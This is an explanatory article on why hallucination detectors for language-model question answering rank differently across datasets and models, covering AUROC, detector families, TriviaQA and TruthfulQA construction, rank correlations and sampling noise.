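# Why hallucination detectors rank differently across question-answering datasets

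## Detectors, datasets and the score used to rank them

A hallucination is an answer from a language model that is false or, when the question comes with a passage of text, that the passage does not support. False answers read as fluently as true ones. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. A question-answering service can use these scores to withhold doubtful answers or to send the question to a search engine.

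Researchers have built many hallucination detectors and compare them on question-answering datasets, which are collections of questions with known answers. The rankings change from one dataset to the next. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, eight of them for question answering, and found that no family of detectors performed best on every dataset.

### How a test runs

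A test begins with a dataset that gives each question a reference answer, which it counts as correct. The researcher puts each question to a language model and records its answer. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) used a one-line prompt that asked for a concise answer. A labelling rule then compares the model's answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. *HaloScope* counted an answer as right when an automatic measure scored its similarity to the reference answer above 0.5. Li and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the answers and dropped the cases in which the tested model had declined to answer.

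The detector works separately from the labelling. It takes the question, the answer and sometimes numbers from inside the model, and produces one score. It never receives the reference answer, because in real use there is none. Some detectors also need extra answers to the same question, which researchers sample from the model at random. Du and colleagues sampled ten per question, and Li and colleagues sampled five. Researchers don't label these extra answers, because they use them only to produce the score. Other detectors need training, so researchers split the questions. Li and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%.

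### AUROC, worked on six answers

The test produces a list of answers, each with a label and a score, and nearly every paper summarizes that list with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). At each possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector catches against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

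Suppose a model answers six questions and a detector scores the answers as follows.

| Answer | Label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.90 |
| B | right | 0.70 |
| C | wrong | 0.60 |
| D | wrong | 0.40 |
| E | right | 0.30 |
| F | right | 0.10 |

Three wrong answers and three right ones make 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. Answer A scores above all three right answers, which puts three pairs in the correct order. Answers C and D each score above E and F but below B, which adds four more. Seven of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

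AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score in the table by ten leaves it at 0.78. But the division matters to an operator who withholds every answer scoring above 0.5. With the original scores, the operator would withhold A, B and C, which catches two of the three wrong answers but also withholds one right one. After the division, no score exceeds 0.5, so the operator withholds nothing. AUROC therefore doesn't help in choosing a threshold, and a high AUROC on two datasets does not mean that the same threshold would suit both.

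AUROC also ignores the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinations. If the table held ten copies of each right answer, 70 of 90 pairs would be in the correct order and the AUROC would be unchanged. But an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would now withhold twelve answers, only two of them wrong. Ignoring the base rate partly helps when comparing datasets, because base rates differ widely. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, tested a model that answered 82.3% of questions correctly when it had a passage to read and 50.6% on trivia questions without one. But results in use can differ widely even when AUROCs are equal. For this reason, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also report how accurate the remaining answers are after a system refuses the most doubtful ones.

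An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector tends to give right answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Reversing the sign of its scores would turn an AUROC of 0.42 into 0.58, but an operator would have to know in advance that the reversal was needed.

### Likelihood-based detectors

Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a probability for every possible token. Likelihood-based detectors use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the reasoning with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentioned Messi puts most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and the one the model picks may well be wrong.

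The simplest detector of this kind is the sequence probability. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A small product signals risk, so the detector's score is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, and long answers therefore tend to look riskier than short ones. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

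$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right).$$

Dividing by length can reverse a ranking. For example, one answer might have two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and another ten tokens with probability 0.9 each. The longer answer is riskier by sequence probability (0.35 against 0.45) but safer by perplexity (1.11 against 1.49). Farquhar and colleagues remark that dividing by length has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the exponential out of the perplexity formula, which changes the scores but not their order, so AUROC stays the same.

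### Sampling-based detectors

A sampling-based detector puts the same question to the model several times and measures how much the answers differ. The assumption is that a model with the relevant knowledge will keep giving the same answer, while invented answers will vary. No detector in this family can catch a false answer that the model repeats every time.

Length-normalised entropy is the closest to perplexity. It takes $K$ sampled answers $y^1, \dots, y^K$, the $k$-th having $T_k$ tokens, and averages the logarithm of their perplexities:

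$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \log p(y^k_t \mid y^k_{<t}, x).$$

Li and colleagues also include a detector called "length-normalised entropy", but the formula they print does not divide by length. Results reported under that name in two papers can therefore come from different calculations.

Lexical similarity needs no probabilities. It compares the wording of every pair of sampled answers and takes the average:

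$$S(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(y^i, y^j).$$

The similarity function is usually ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. High similarity means low risk, so the detector's score is $-S(x)$. However, similar wording doesn't always mean similar meaning. Two sentences that differ only in a date share almost all their words but still contradict each other.

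SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, compares the answer under test with each sample and can do so by meaning. One version uses a natural language inference model, a small model whose training task is to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The risk score of the $i$-th sentence $r_i$ of the answer, given $N$ samples $S^1, \dots, S^N$, is the average probability of contradiction:

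$$s(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n).$$

Another version asks a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the sample supports the sentence. Manakul and colleagues designed the method for longer texts. They scored 1,908 sentences from 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, with 20 samples for each passage. For question answering, researchers have to turn the sentence scores into one score per answer, and Li and colleagues take the highest.

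Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups the sampled answers by meaning before it measures their spread. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Sort them into clusters. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, read in the light of the question. "Paris" alone implies nothing about France, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence.
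3. Add up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each cluster $c$, and compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the clusters:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two into one cluster with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues added a "discrete" version for models whose probabilities are unavailable, which uses the share of samples in a cluster instead of its probability. Nine samples that mean Paris and one that means London again give 0.33.

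In the experiments of Kuhn and colleagues, ten sampled answers contained on average 3.89 distinct meanings when the model got a trivia question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. On questions about a supplied passage, the gap was much narrower, with 1.77 meanings for wrong answers and 1.27 for right ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy was also lower on these questions, at 0.77 compared with 0.83 on trivia. The result also depends on the researcher's choice of temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and on how finely the clustering step divides meanings. An intermediate temperature of 0.5 worked best on the trivia questions, whereas Li and colleagues sampled at 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, for which some samples gave the year and others the full date. The clustering treated these as different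 answers, so the detector wrongly reported a likely error.

EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, measures the same kind of spread inside the model. For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations or hidden states. EigenScore takes one such list for each of the $K$ sampled answers, from the last token in a middle layer, and forms the $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how closely the lists resemble one another. The score is

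$$E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$ and $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. If ten samples have identical activations, nine of the ten eigenvalues equal $\alpha$, whose logarithm is −6.9, and the score is very low. Samples with different meanings raise more of the eigenvalues and with them the score.

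Semantic entropy, length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and EigenScore are calculated from the sampled answers alone, without the answer under test. They measure how uncertain the model is about a question, so any answer to that question would get the same score.

### Self-assessment detectors

A self-assessment detector asks the model about its own answer. For P(True), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), show the model the question and its proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The detector reads the probability that the model gives to the option "True", and the risk score is

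$$s(x, y) = 1 - P(\text{True} \mid x, y).$$

The prompt may also contain other sampled answers to the question, for comparison. Farquhar and colleagues also include up to 20 solved examples that show whether earlier answers were right, which amounts to a little training on the dataset. Du and colleagues give no examples, so the two groups test rather different detectors under the same name.

Without examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) poorly calibrated, with typical values close to 50%. When a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right, for example. Poor calibration is a serious problem for an operator who takes the percentages at face value, but it doesn't necessarily lower the AUROC. If every right answer got 51% and every wrong one 49%, the AUROC would be 1.

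Stated confidence is simpler still and, unlike P(True), needs only the model's text output. The researcher asks the model to state how sure it is as a number, and the risk score is one minus that number, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues extract the number with a program and enter 0.5 when it finds none.

### Detectors that read internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. The best-known example is SAPLMA, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose name stands for "Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations". With $h$ for the activations, its risk score can be written as

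$$s(h) = 1 - \sigma(g(h)),$$

where $g$ is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into a probability that the statement is true. As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) recounts, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on statements labelled true or false. They took activations from five layers of two models with about 7 billion parameters, and each time trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rebuilds the probe with the activations of the final token, tries six layers and reports the best one. Li and colleagues instead average the activations over the whole answer by default and use a smaller network.

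SAPLMA needs many labelled examples, and two other methods aim to do without them. Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, comes from Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They answer each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and train a probe on the activations of the two resulting statements. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probe's outputs for the pair, the training minimises the average over all pairs of

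$$\left(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\right)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The second rules out the trivial solution in which both outputs are 0.5. Neither term fixes whether a high output means "true" or "false", because reversing all of a probe's outputs leaves the first term unchanged and, when the pair adds up to one, the second too. Li and colleagues use labelled answers to determine which it is.

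HaloScope, the method of Du and colleagues, starts from a large pile of the model's own answers, without labels. It centres their activations around the average and finds the main directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which they vary, with strengths $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$. Each answer, with centred activations $f_i$, then gets the value

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j \langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2,$$

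which is large for answers far from the centre along those directions. HaloScope provisionally counts answers above a cut-off as hallucinations and the rest as true, and trains a classifier on this division. The classifier's output is higher for true answers, so it has to be reversed to serve as a risk score. Du and colleagues justify the first step by supposing that most answers are true and that the false ones lie further out. That supposition is less safe on a dataset where the model is usually wrong. Some labels remain necessary as well: the authors choose the layer, the cut-off and the number of directions with the help of 100 validation questions. Li and colleagues, in their version, choose the settings on the labelled training answers.

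### What each detector needs from the model

Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they require. Black-box methods need only text, grey-box methods need token probabilities as well, and white-box methods need activations.

| Detector | Access to the model | Extra sampled answers | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | token probabilities | no | no |
| Length-normalised entropy | token probabilities | yes | no |
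| Lexical similarity, SelfCheckGPT | text | yes | no |
| Semantic entropy | token probabilities; text for the discrete version | yes | no |
| EigenScore | activations | yes | no |
| P(True) | token probabilities | optional | optional, as examples in the prompt |
| Stated confidence | text | no | no |
| SAPLMA | activations | no | yes |
| CCS | activations | no | to settle the direction |
| HaloScope | activations | no | to choose settings |

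A test that covers every row needs a model whose activations can be inspected, which in practice means one that anyone can download. Most tests use such models with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Li and colleagues ran their full comparison on four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and a partial one on a model of 70 billion. Du and colleagues used models of about 7 to 13 billion, as did Chen and colleagues. The resulting ranking of detectors may not hold for larger models. Farquhar and colleagues found that the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 from 7 to 70 billion parameters, while P(True) seemed to improve with size.

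### Four datasets that recur

Du and colleagues tested their detectors on four datasets that appear again and again in this literature.

- **TruthfulQA** has 817 questions on matters about which many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you eat after 8pm. The model answers from memory, and the danger is that it repeats the misconception.
- **TriviaQA** consists of quiz questions, for instance on who followed Arthur Balfour as British Prime Minister. The model again answers from memory, and most reference answers are one or two words long.
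- **CoQA** consists of conversations about a passage, which might be a story or a film review. The passage is part of the prompt, so the model can look for the answer instead of recalling it.
- **TyDiQA-GP** also supplies a passage with each question, and it belongs to a dataset that covers many languages. Du and colleagues used only its English part, with 3,696 questions.

TruthfulQA and CoQA provoke different kinds of error, and only CoQA gives the model a passage to read, so detectors could rank differently on the two datasets for more than one reason.

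## How much the rankings change

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the order of detectors is on two datasets. It is 1 when the orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The papers discussed here do not report it, so all the rank correlations below are new calculations from their published AUROCs.

### Nine detectors on four datasets

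The table ranks the nine baseline detectors from Du and colleagues' 2024 comparison by AUROC on answers from Llama-2-7b, with 1 for the highest. It leaves out HaloScope, which came first on all four datasets, and a variant of CCS that Du and colleagues built.

| Detector | TriviaQA | CoQA | TruthfulQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| EigenScore | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
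| SelfCheckGPT | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Semantic entropy | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| CCS | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| P(True) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of detector $i$, and there are $n$ detectors without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

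For TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, the squared differences, read down the table, are 16, 36, 16, 9, 1, 16, 16, 1 and 9. They add up to 120, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 120}{9 \times 80} = 0.$$

The order of the nine detectors on TriviaQA doesn't help predict their order on TruthfulQA. Between TriviaQA and CoQA, the squared differences in rank add up to only 20, and the rank correlation is 0.83. Between TriviaQA and TyDiQA-GP, they add up to 170, and the correlation is −0.42. Lexical similarity has the highest AUROC of the nine on TriviaQA (0.76) and the lowest on TyDiQA-GP (0.44, worse than chance). Perplexity is fifth on TriviaQA and first on TyDiQA-GP. Language cannot be the reason, because all the questions were in English.

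With only nine detectors, the correlation between two unrelated orders would vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35. The agreement between TriviaQA and CoQA is well outside that range, but the −0.42 is only slightly more than one standard deviation below zero. It therefore doesn't establish that the order on TyDiQA-GP tends to be reversed, although the two datasets clearly don't share an order.

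### Seventeen datasets and four models

Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Eight are question-answering datasets, which include multiple-choice questions and questions that require facts from several documents. The other nine cover summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, mathematics, science, code, the use of software tools, and reading comprehension in many languages. The four main models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and Llama-3.3-70B was also tested on seven of the datasets. For each model and dataset, all detectors score the same stored answers and are evaluated against the same labels, and the sampling-based detectors use the same extra answers. The results table has 17 rows because it lists two versions of SelfCheckGPT.

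Averaged over all 17 datasets, the white-box family of detectors leads narrowly on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, grey-box detectors lead with an average AUROC of 0.665, against 0.661 for black-box and 0.659 for white-box. Detectors within a family differ far more. On the same model, the white-box probe MIND averages 0.75, while CCS, also white-box, averages 0.57, so knowing which family does best helps little in choosing a detector.

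On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, four detectors each rank first on at least one of the eight question-answering datasets. PRISM, a probe that reads activations after a special prompt, ranks first on four datasets and MIND on two. SelfCheckGPT ranks first on TriviaQA, although it uses only text and needs no training.

The next table shows the correlation between detector rankings on TriviaQA and on other datasets. The first two rows use the nine detectors of Du and colleagues, whose second model was OPT-6.7b. The last two use the 17 rows of results from Li and colleagues. Belebele, their multilingual dataset, consists of multiple-choice questions about passages.

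| Source and tested model | CoQA | TruthfulQA | TyDiQA-GP | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, Llama-2-7b | 0.83 | 0.00 | −0.42 | – |
| Du and colleagues, OPT-6.7b | 0.63 | −0.30 | −0.02 | – |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | 0.23 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.40 | – | 0.49 |

In every row, TriviaQA agrees best with CoQA, even though CoQA supplies a passage and TriviaQA does not. It always agrees less with TruthfulQA, but how much less depends on the study. The extra detectors in Li and colleagues' study don't account for the gap between 0.00 and 0.64. They include several probes trained on labelled answers, which do well on both datasets and could raise the correlation, but the nine detectors that the two studies share give 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same as all 17 rows. The nine include the natural language inference version of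 SelfCheckGPT.

### The order also changes with the model

Changing the model can reorder detectors as much as changing the dataset. In Li and colleagues' results, the detector rankings for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B correlate at 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.1-8B alone, the rankings on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA correlate at 0.64.

The semantic entropy probe, a classifier designed to predict semantic entropy from activations, changes rank the most on TruthfulQA. It ranks third of 17 on Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.77, and sixteenth on Qwen3-8B, with 0.58. On CoQA, P(True) rises from sixth on Llama-3.1-8B to first on Qwen3-8B.

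The older results show the same instability. In Du and colleagues' results, the rankings of nine detectors on Llama-2-7b and OPT-6.7b are similar for TriviaQA (rank correlation 0.70) but unrelated for TyDiQA-GP (−0.08). A ranking therefore depends on both the dataset and the model. A paper that tests one model on several datasets can't show which of its rankings would hold for another model.

### How much of the change is noise

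Du and colleagues tested on a quarter of each dataset, which makes about 204 questions for TruthfulQA and 2,490 for TriviaQA. A different random quarter would have given somewhat different AUROCs. The standard error describes the typical size of such differences. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ wrong and $n_0$ right answers, the Hanley–McNeil formula approximates it as

$$\mathrm{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

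with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. If half the answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.60, the standard error is 0.040 on TruthfulQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, which is 0.08 on TruthfulQA and 0.02 on TriviaQA. At the same total size, the intervals become wider when one kind of answer is much rarer than the other.

With Llama-2-7b, all nine baselines score between 0.52 and 0.62 on TruthfulQA. An interval of ±0.08 around a detector in the middle would cover all nine, so a different set of 204 questions could easily reorder them. Such random reordering pulls a rank correlation towards zero, so the correlation of 0.00 between TriviaQA and TruthfulQA probably understates the true agreement. Even TriviaQA has near-ties. SelfCheckGPT scores 0.0001 higher than semantic entropy there, and with OPT-6.7b the top six detectors are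 within 0.02 of one another.

The reversal between lexical similarity and perplexity is too large to be noise. Perplexity leads by 0.34 on TyDiQA-GP, with 924 test questions and a standard error of about 0.02. Lexical similarity leads by 0.04 on TriviaQA, more than twice the standard error of the difference.

Li and colleagues estimate the noise for ten detectors on Llama-3.2-3B by drawing test answers at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the AUROC each time. On TruthfulQA, with 154 test answers, perplexity has an AUROC of 0.56 and a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.64. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, its AUROC is 0.83 and the interval is only 0.81 to 0.85.

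#### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

Overlapping intervals do not show that two detectors are equally good. Both score the same answers, so a test set that happens to contain many easy cases raises both AUROCs together, and the difference between them varies less than either one. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(A)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(B)^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}(A)\,\mathrm{SE}(B)},$$

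where $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated test sets. Suppose each has a standard error of 0.04. If $r$ were 0, the difference would have a standard error of 0.057, and a lead of 0.05 would mean little. If $r$ were 0.8, the standard error would be 0.025, and the same lead would be about twice its standard error.

Researchers can make this paired comparison by resampling the test answers, as Li and colleagues did, and recalculating both detectors' AUROCs on each sample. This requires the scores for individual answers, which a table of AUROCs doesn't contain. Li and colleagues warn that their intervals are not significance tests between pairs of detectors. To establish a reversal, researchers must show that one detector clearly leads on the first dataset and the other clearly leads on the second.

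#### Noise from training and sampling

Redrawing the test answers captures only part of the uncertainty. Li and colleagues did not retrain the detectors, sample the extra answers again or repeat the labelling, and they used a single random seed throughout. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly split each dataset into training and test questions five times. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8b, they report AUROCs of 0.58 ± 0.06 for HaloScope and 0.81 ± 0.03 for perplexity, which needs no training. Rankings that include trained detectors can therefore change with the choice of training questions as well as test questions.

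### Problems in the larger comparison

Several patterns in the results of Li and colleagues call for caution.

**No AUROC in the per-dataset table falls below 0.5.** The table has more than a thousand results, many of them close to chance, so some should fall below 0.5, as nine of the 72 baseline results do in Du and colleagues' table. Li and colleagues write in their appendix that they choose the direction of the scores using the full test set, as in their main evaluation. This appears to explain why no result is below 0.5, because such a rule reverses the scores of any detector that would otherwise fall below it. An operator without test labels couldn't do this.

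Reversing scores after the fact hides changes that a comparison of datasets should reveal. It would change the correlation between TriviaQA and TyDiQA-GP in Du and colleagues' Llama-2-7b results from −0.42 to −0.08. In *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a detector based on how much activations vary between samples has an AUROC of 0.82 on the question-answering dataset HaluBench and 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Reversing its TruthfulQA scores would raise the second figure to 0.73 and make the detector look dependable on both datasets.

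The rule also inflates the AUROC of useless detectors, especially on small test sets. After the reversal, a detector that scores answers at random would average an AUROC of about 0.54 on 154 answers, half of them wrong, and 0.51 on 1,964 answers.

HaloScope's AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, expressed as percentages, match to two decimal places on nine of the 17 datasets, including TriviaQA, CoQA and TruthfulQA. The two models have different activations and should give different answers, so the most likely explanation is that some of one model's results ended up in the other's row.

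On Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets. Li and colleagues explain that when the token probabilities of the sampled answers are missing, their program uses those of the single tested answer instead. The resulting score ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, so the table probably reports perplexity twice for those datasets.

**One test set seems to be tiny.** On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 15 of the 17 AUROCs for Qwen3-8B are multiples of 1/64, and the other two are halfway between multiples, as ties would produce. This suggests that the test set has only 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, for example from eight wrong and eight right answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, the same dataset has 996 test answers. P(True) has an AUROC of 0.97 on the apparently tiny set, which raises its average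 over the eight question-answering datasets from 0.74 to 0.77.

These faults don't overturn the main finding. Du and colleagues' results, which include AUROCs below 0.5, also show low agreement between TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. But small differences in the larger table, and any result for HaloScope on the two smaller Llama models, deserve little weight.

### One detector in three papers

HaloScope on TruthfulQA shows how much a single result can vary between papers.

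| Source | Tested model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.51 |

Sampling error is too small to explain this, since the gap between the first two figures is more than three times its standard error. The choice of model doesn't fully explain it either. Du and colleagues tried four models and obtained between 0.73 and 0.82, while Li and colleagues tried five and obtained between 0.54 and 0.61. Two of the groups tested Llama-3.3-70B and obtained similar results, 0.54 and 0.51.

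The three groups ran different versions of the method and used different labelling rules. Du and colleagues take the activations of the last token, choose the layer using validation questions, and train a small neural network. They found that middle layers worked best and that results declined towards the final layers. Li and colleagues average the activations over the answer, use the final layer by default, and train a simpler classifier.

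Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as a measure of reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the main directions fail to capture. The original score measures the part along those directions, so the two can rank answers quite differently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also took their TruthfulQA answers from the dataset, whereas the other two groups tested answers the model wrote. Because all these differences occurred together, the three results can't show how much each contributed.

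In *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report that HaloScope has an AUROC of 78.64% on TruthfulQA and 77.40% on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7b. Du and colleagues reported the same figures, although Song and colleagues used different settings to generate answers and different judges to label them. Song and colleagues therefore probably copied the numbers rather than replicating the results. Their AUROC of 79.31% on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, a model that Du and colleagues did not test, is better evidence that HaloScope can do well on that dataset.

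Whole rankings differ between papers too. Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested a version of Llama-3.1-8b on TriviaQA, and ten detectors appear in both tables. The two rankings of these detectors correlate at only 0.21. P(True) has an AUROC of 0.56 in the first paper and 0.88 in the second, while CCS has 0.78 and 0.59. Within the paper by Yang and colleagues, the rankings of the same ten detectors on TriviaQA and CoQA correlate at 0.67. Changing the paper can therefore alter a ranking more than changing the dataset, and a ranking pieced together from several papers would mix the effects of the datasets with those of labelling and implementation.

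## Errors a model repeats and errors it guesses

The kind of wrong answer each dataset provokes may explain why detectors rank differently on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Language and supplied passages can't explain it, because both datasets consist of closed-book questions in English, which a model must answer from memory. A person who doesn't know the title of a film may guess differently each time, while someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will give the same answer every time. If language models behave similarly, sampling-based detectors should catch guesses but miss false beliefs.

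### How researchers built the two datasets

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* as a reading test. They collected about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then gathered documents that contained the answers. Tests of hallucination detectors usually leave out the documents. In a sample of 200 questions, 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, such as the names of people or places, and about 74% of the questions included a phrase that narrowed down the type of answer. For example, one question asks for a 1961 commando film inspired by a campaign in the Aegean. A model that doesn't know the answer can still work out that it is a war film, but there are many titles to pick from, so its guesses are likely to vary.

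Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model's training text makes likely. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of the language model GPT-3 repeated the widespread superstition that you will have seven years of bad luck. They contrast these with errors that come from learning too little, such as when GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and answered 14812, a number it had no reason to copy.

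Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely and asked the largest GPT-3 model each one several times. They dropped the questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they learned, they wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Each question has lists of true and false reference answers.

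This filter makes the dataset harder for sampling-based detectors. When a model gives the same right answer every time, such a detector correctly reports a low risk, and the filter removed these easy cases for GPT-3. However, a question stayed in the dataset even if GPT-3 got it wrong only some of the time. TruthfulQA therefore probably provokes both repeated and varying errors, in proportions that depend on the model.

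There is some evidence that imitation causes many of the errors. Larger models were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA, and the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on control questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception, so the structure is unlikely to have caused their errors.

### Semantic entropy on three questions

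Suppose a researcher asks a model three questions, ten times each, and calculates the discrete version of semantic entropy.

| Question | Answer under test | Samples per meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common misconception | wrong | 10 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Trivia the model knows | right | 9, 1 | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Trivia the model guesses | wrong | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 |

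The detector correctly gives the guess the highest risk, but it rates the misconception as less risky than the right answer. Any threshold low enough to flag the misconception would also flag the right answer.

The effect on AUROC depends on how many of the errors are repeated. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{rep}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{guess}}.$$

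Here $q$ is the share of wrong answers that the model repeats every time. $A_{\text{rep}}$ is the probability that a repeated error gets a higher score than a right answer, with ties counting as half, and $A_{\text{guess}}$ is the same probability for the other errors.

For example, suppose the model gives 60% of its right answers unanimously, with an entropy of 0. A repeated error ties with these and scores below the rest, so $A_{\text{rep}}$ is 0.3. Suppose also that $A_{\text{guess}}$ is 0.9. If the model repeats 10% of its errors, the AUROC is 0.84. If it repeats 60% of them, the AUROC falls to 0.54, even though the detector and $A_{\text{guess}}$ are the same.

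Misconceptions do not always produce unanimous answers. If a model gives the false answer with probability 0.9 each time, all ten samples agree on it 35% of the time. With a probability of 0.7, they all agree on it 3% of the time, and a typical split of seven to three has an entropy of 0.61. That is higher than the entropy of the right trivia answer in the table, so the detector would correctly rank the false answer as more likely to be wrong.

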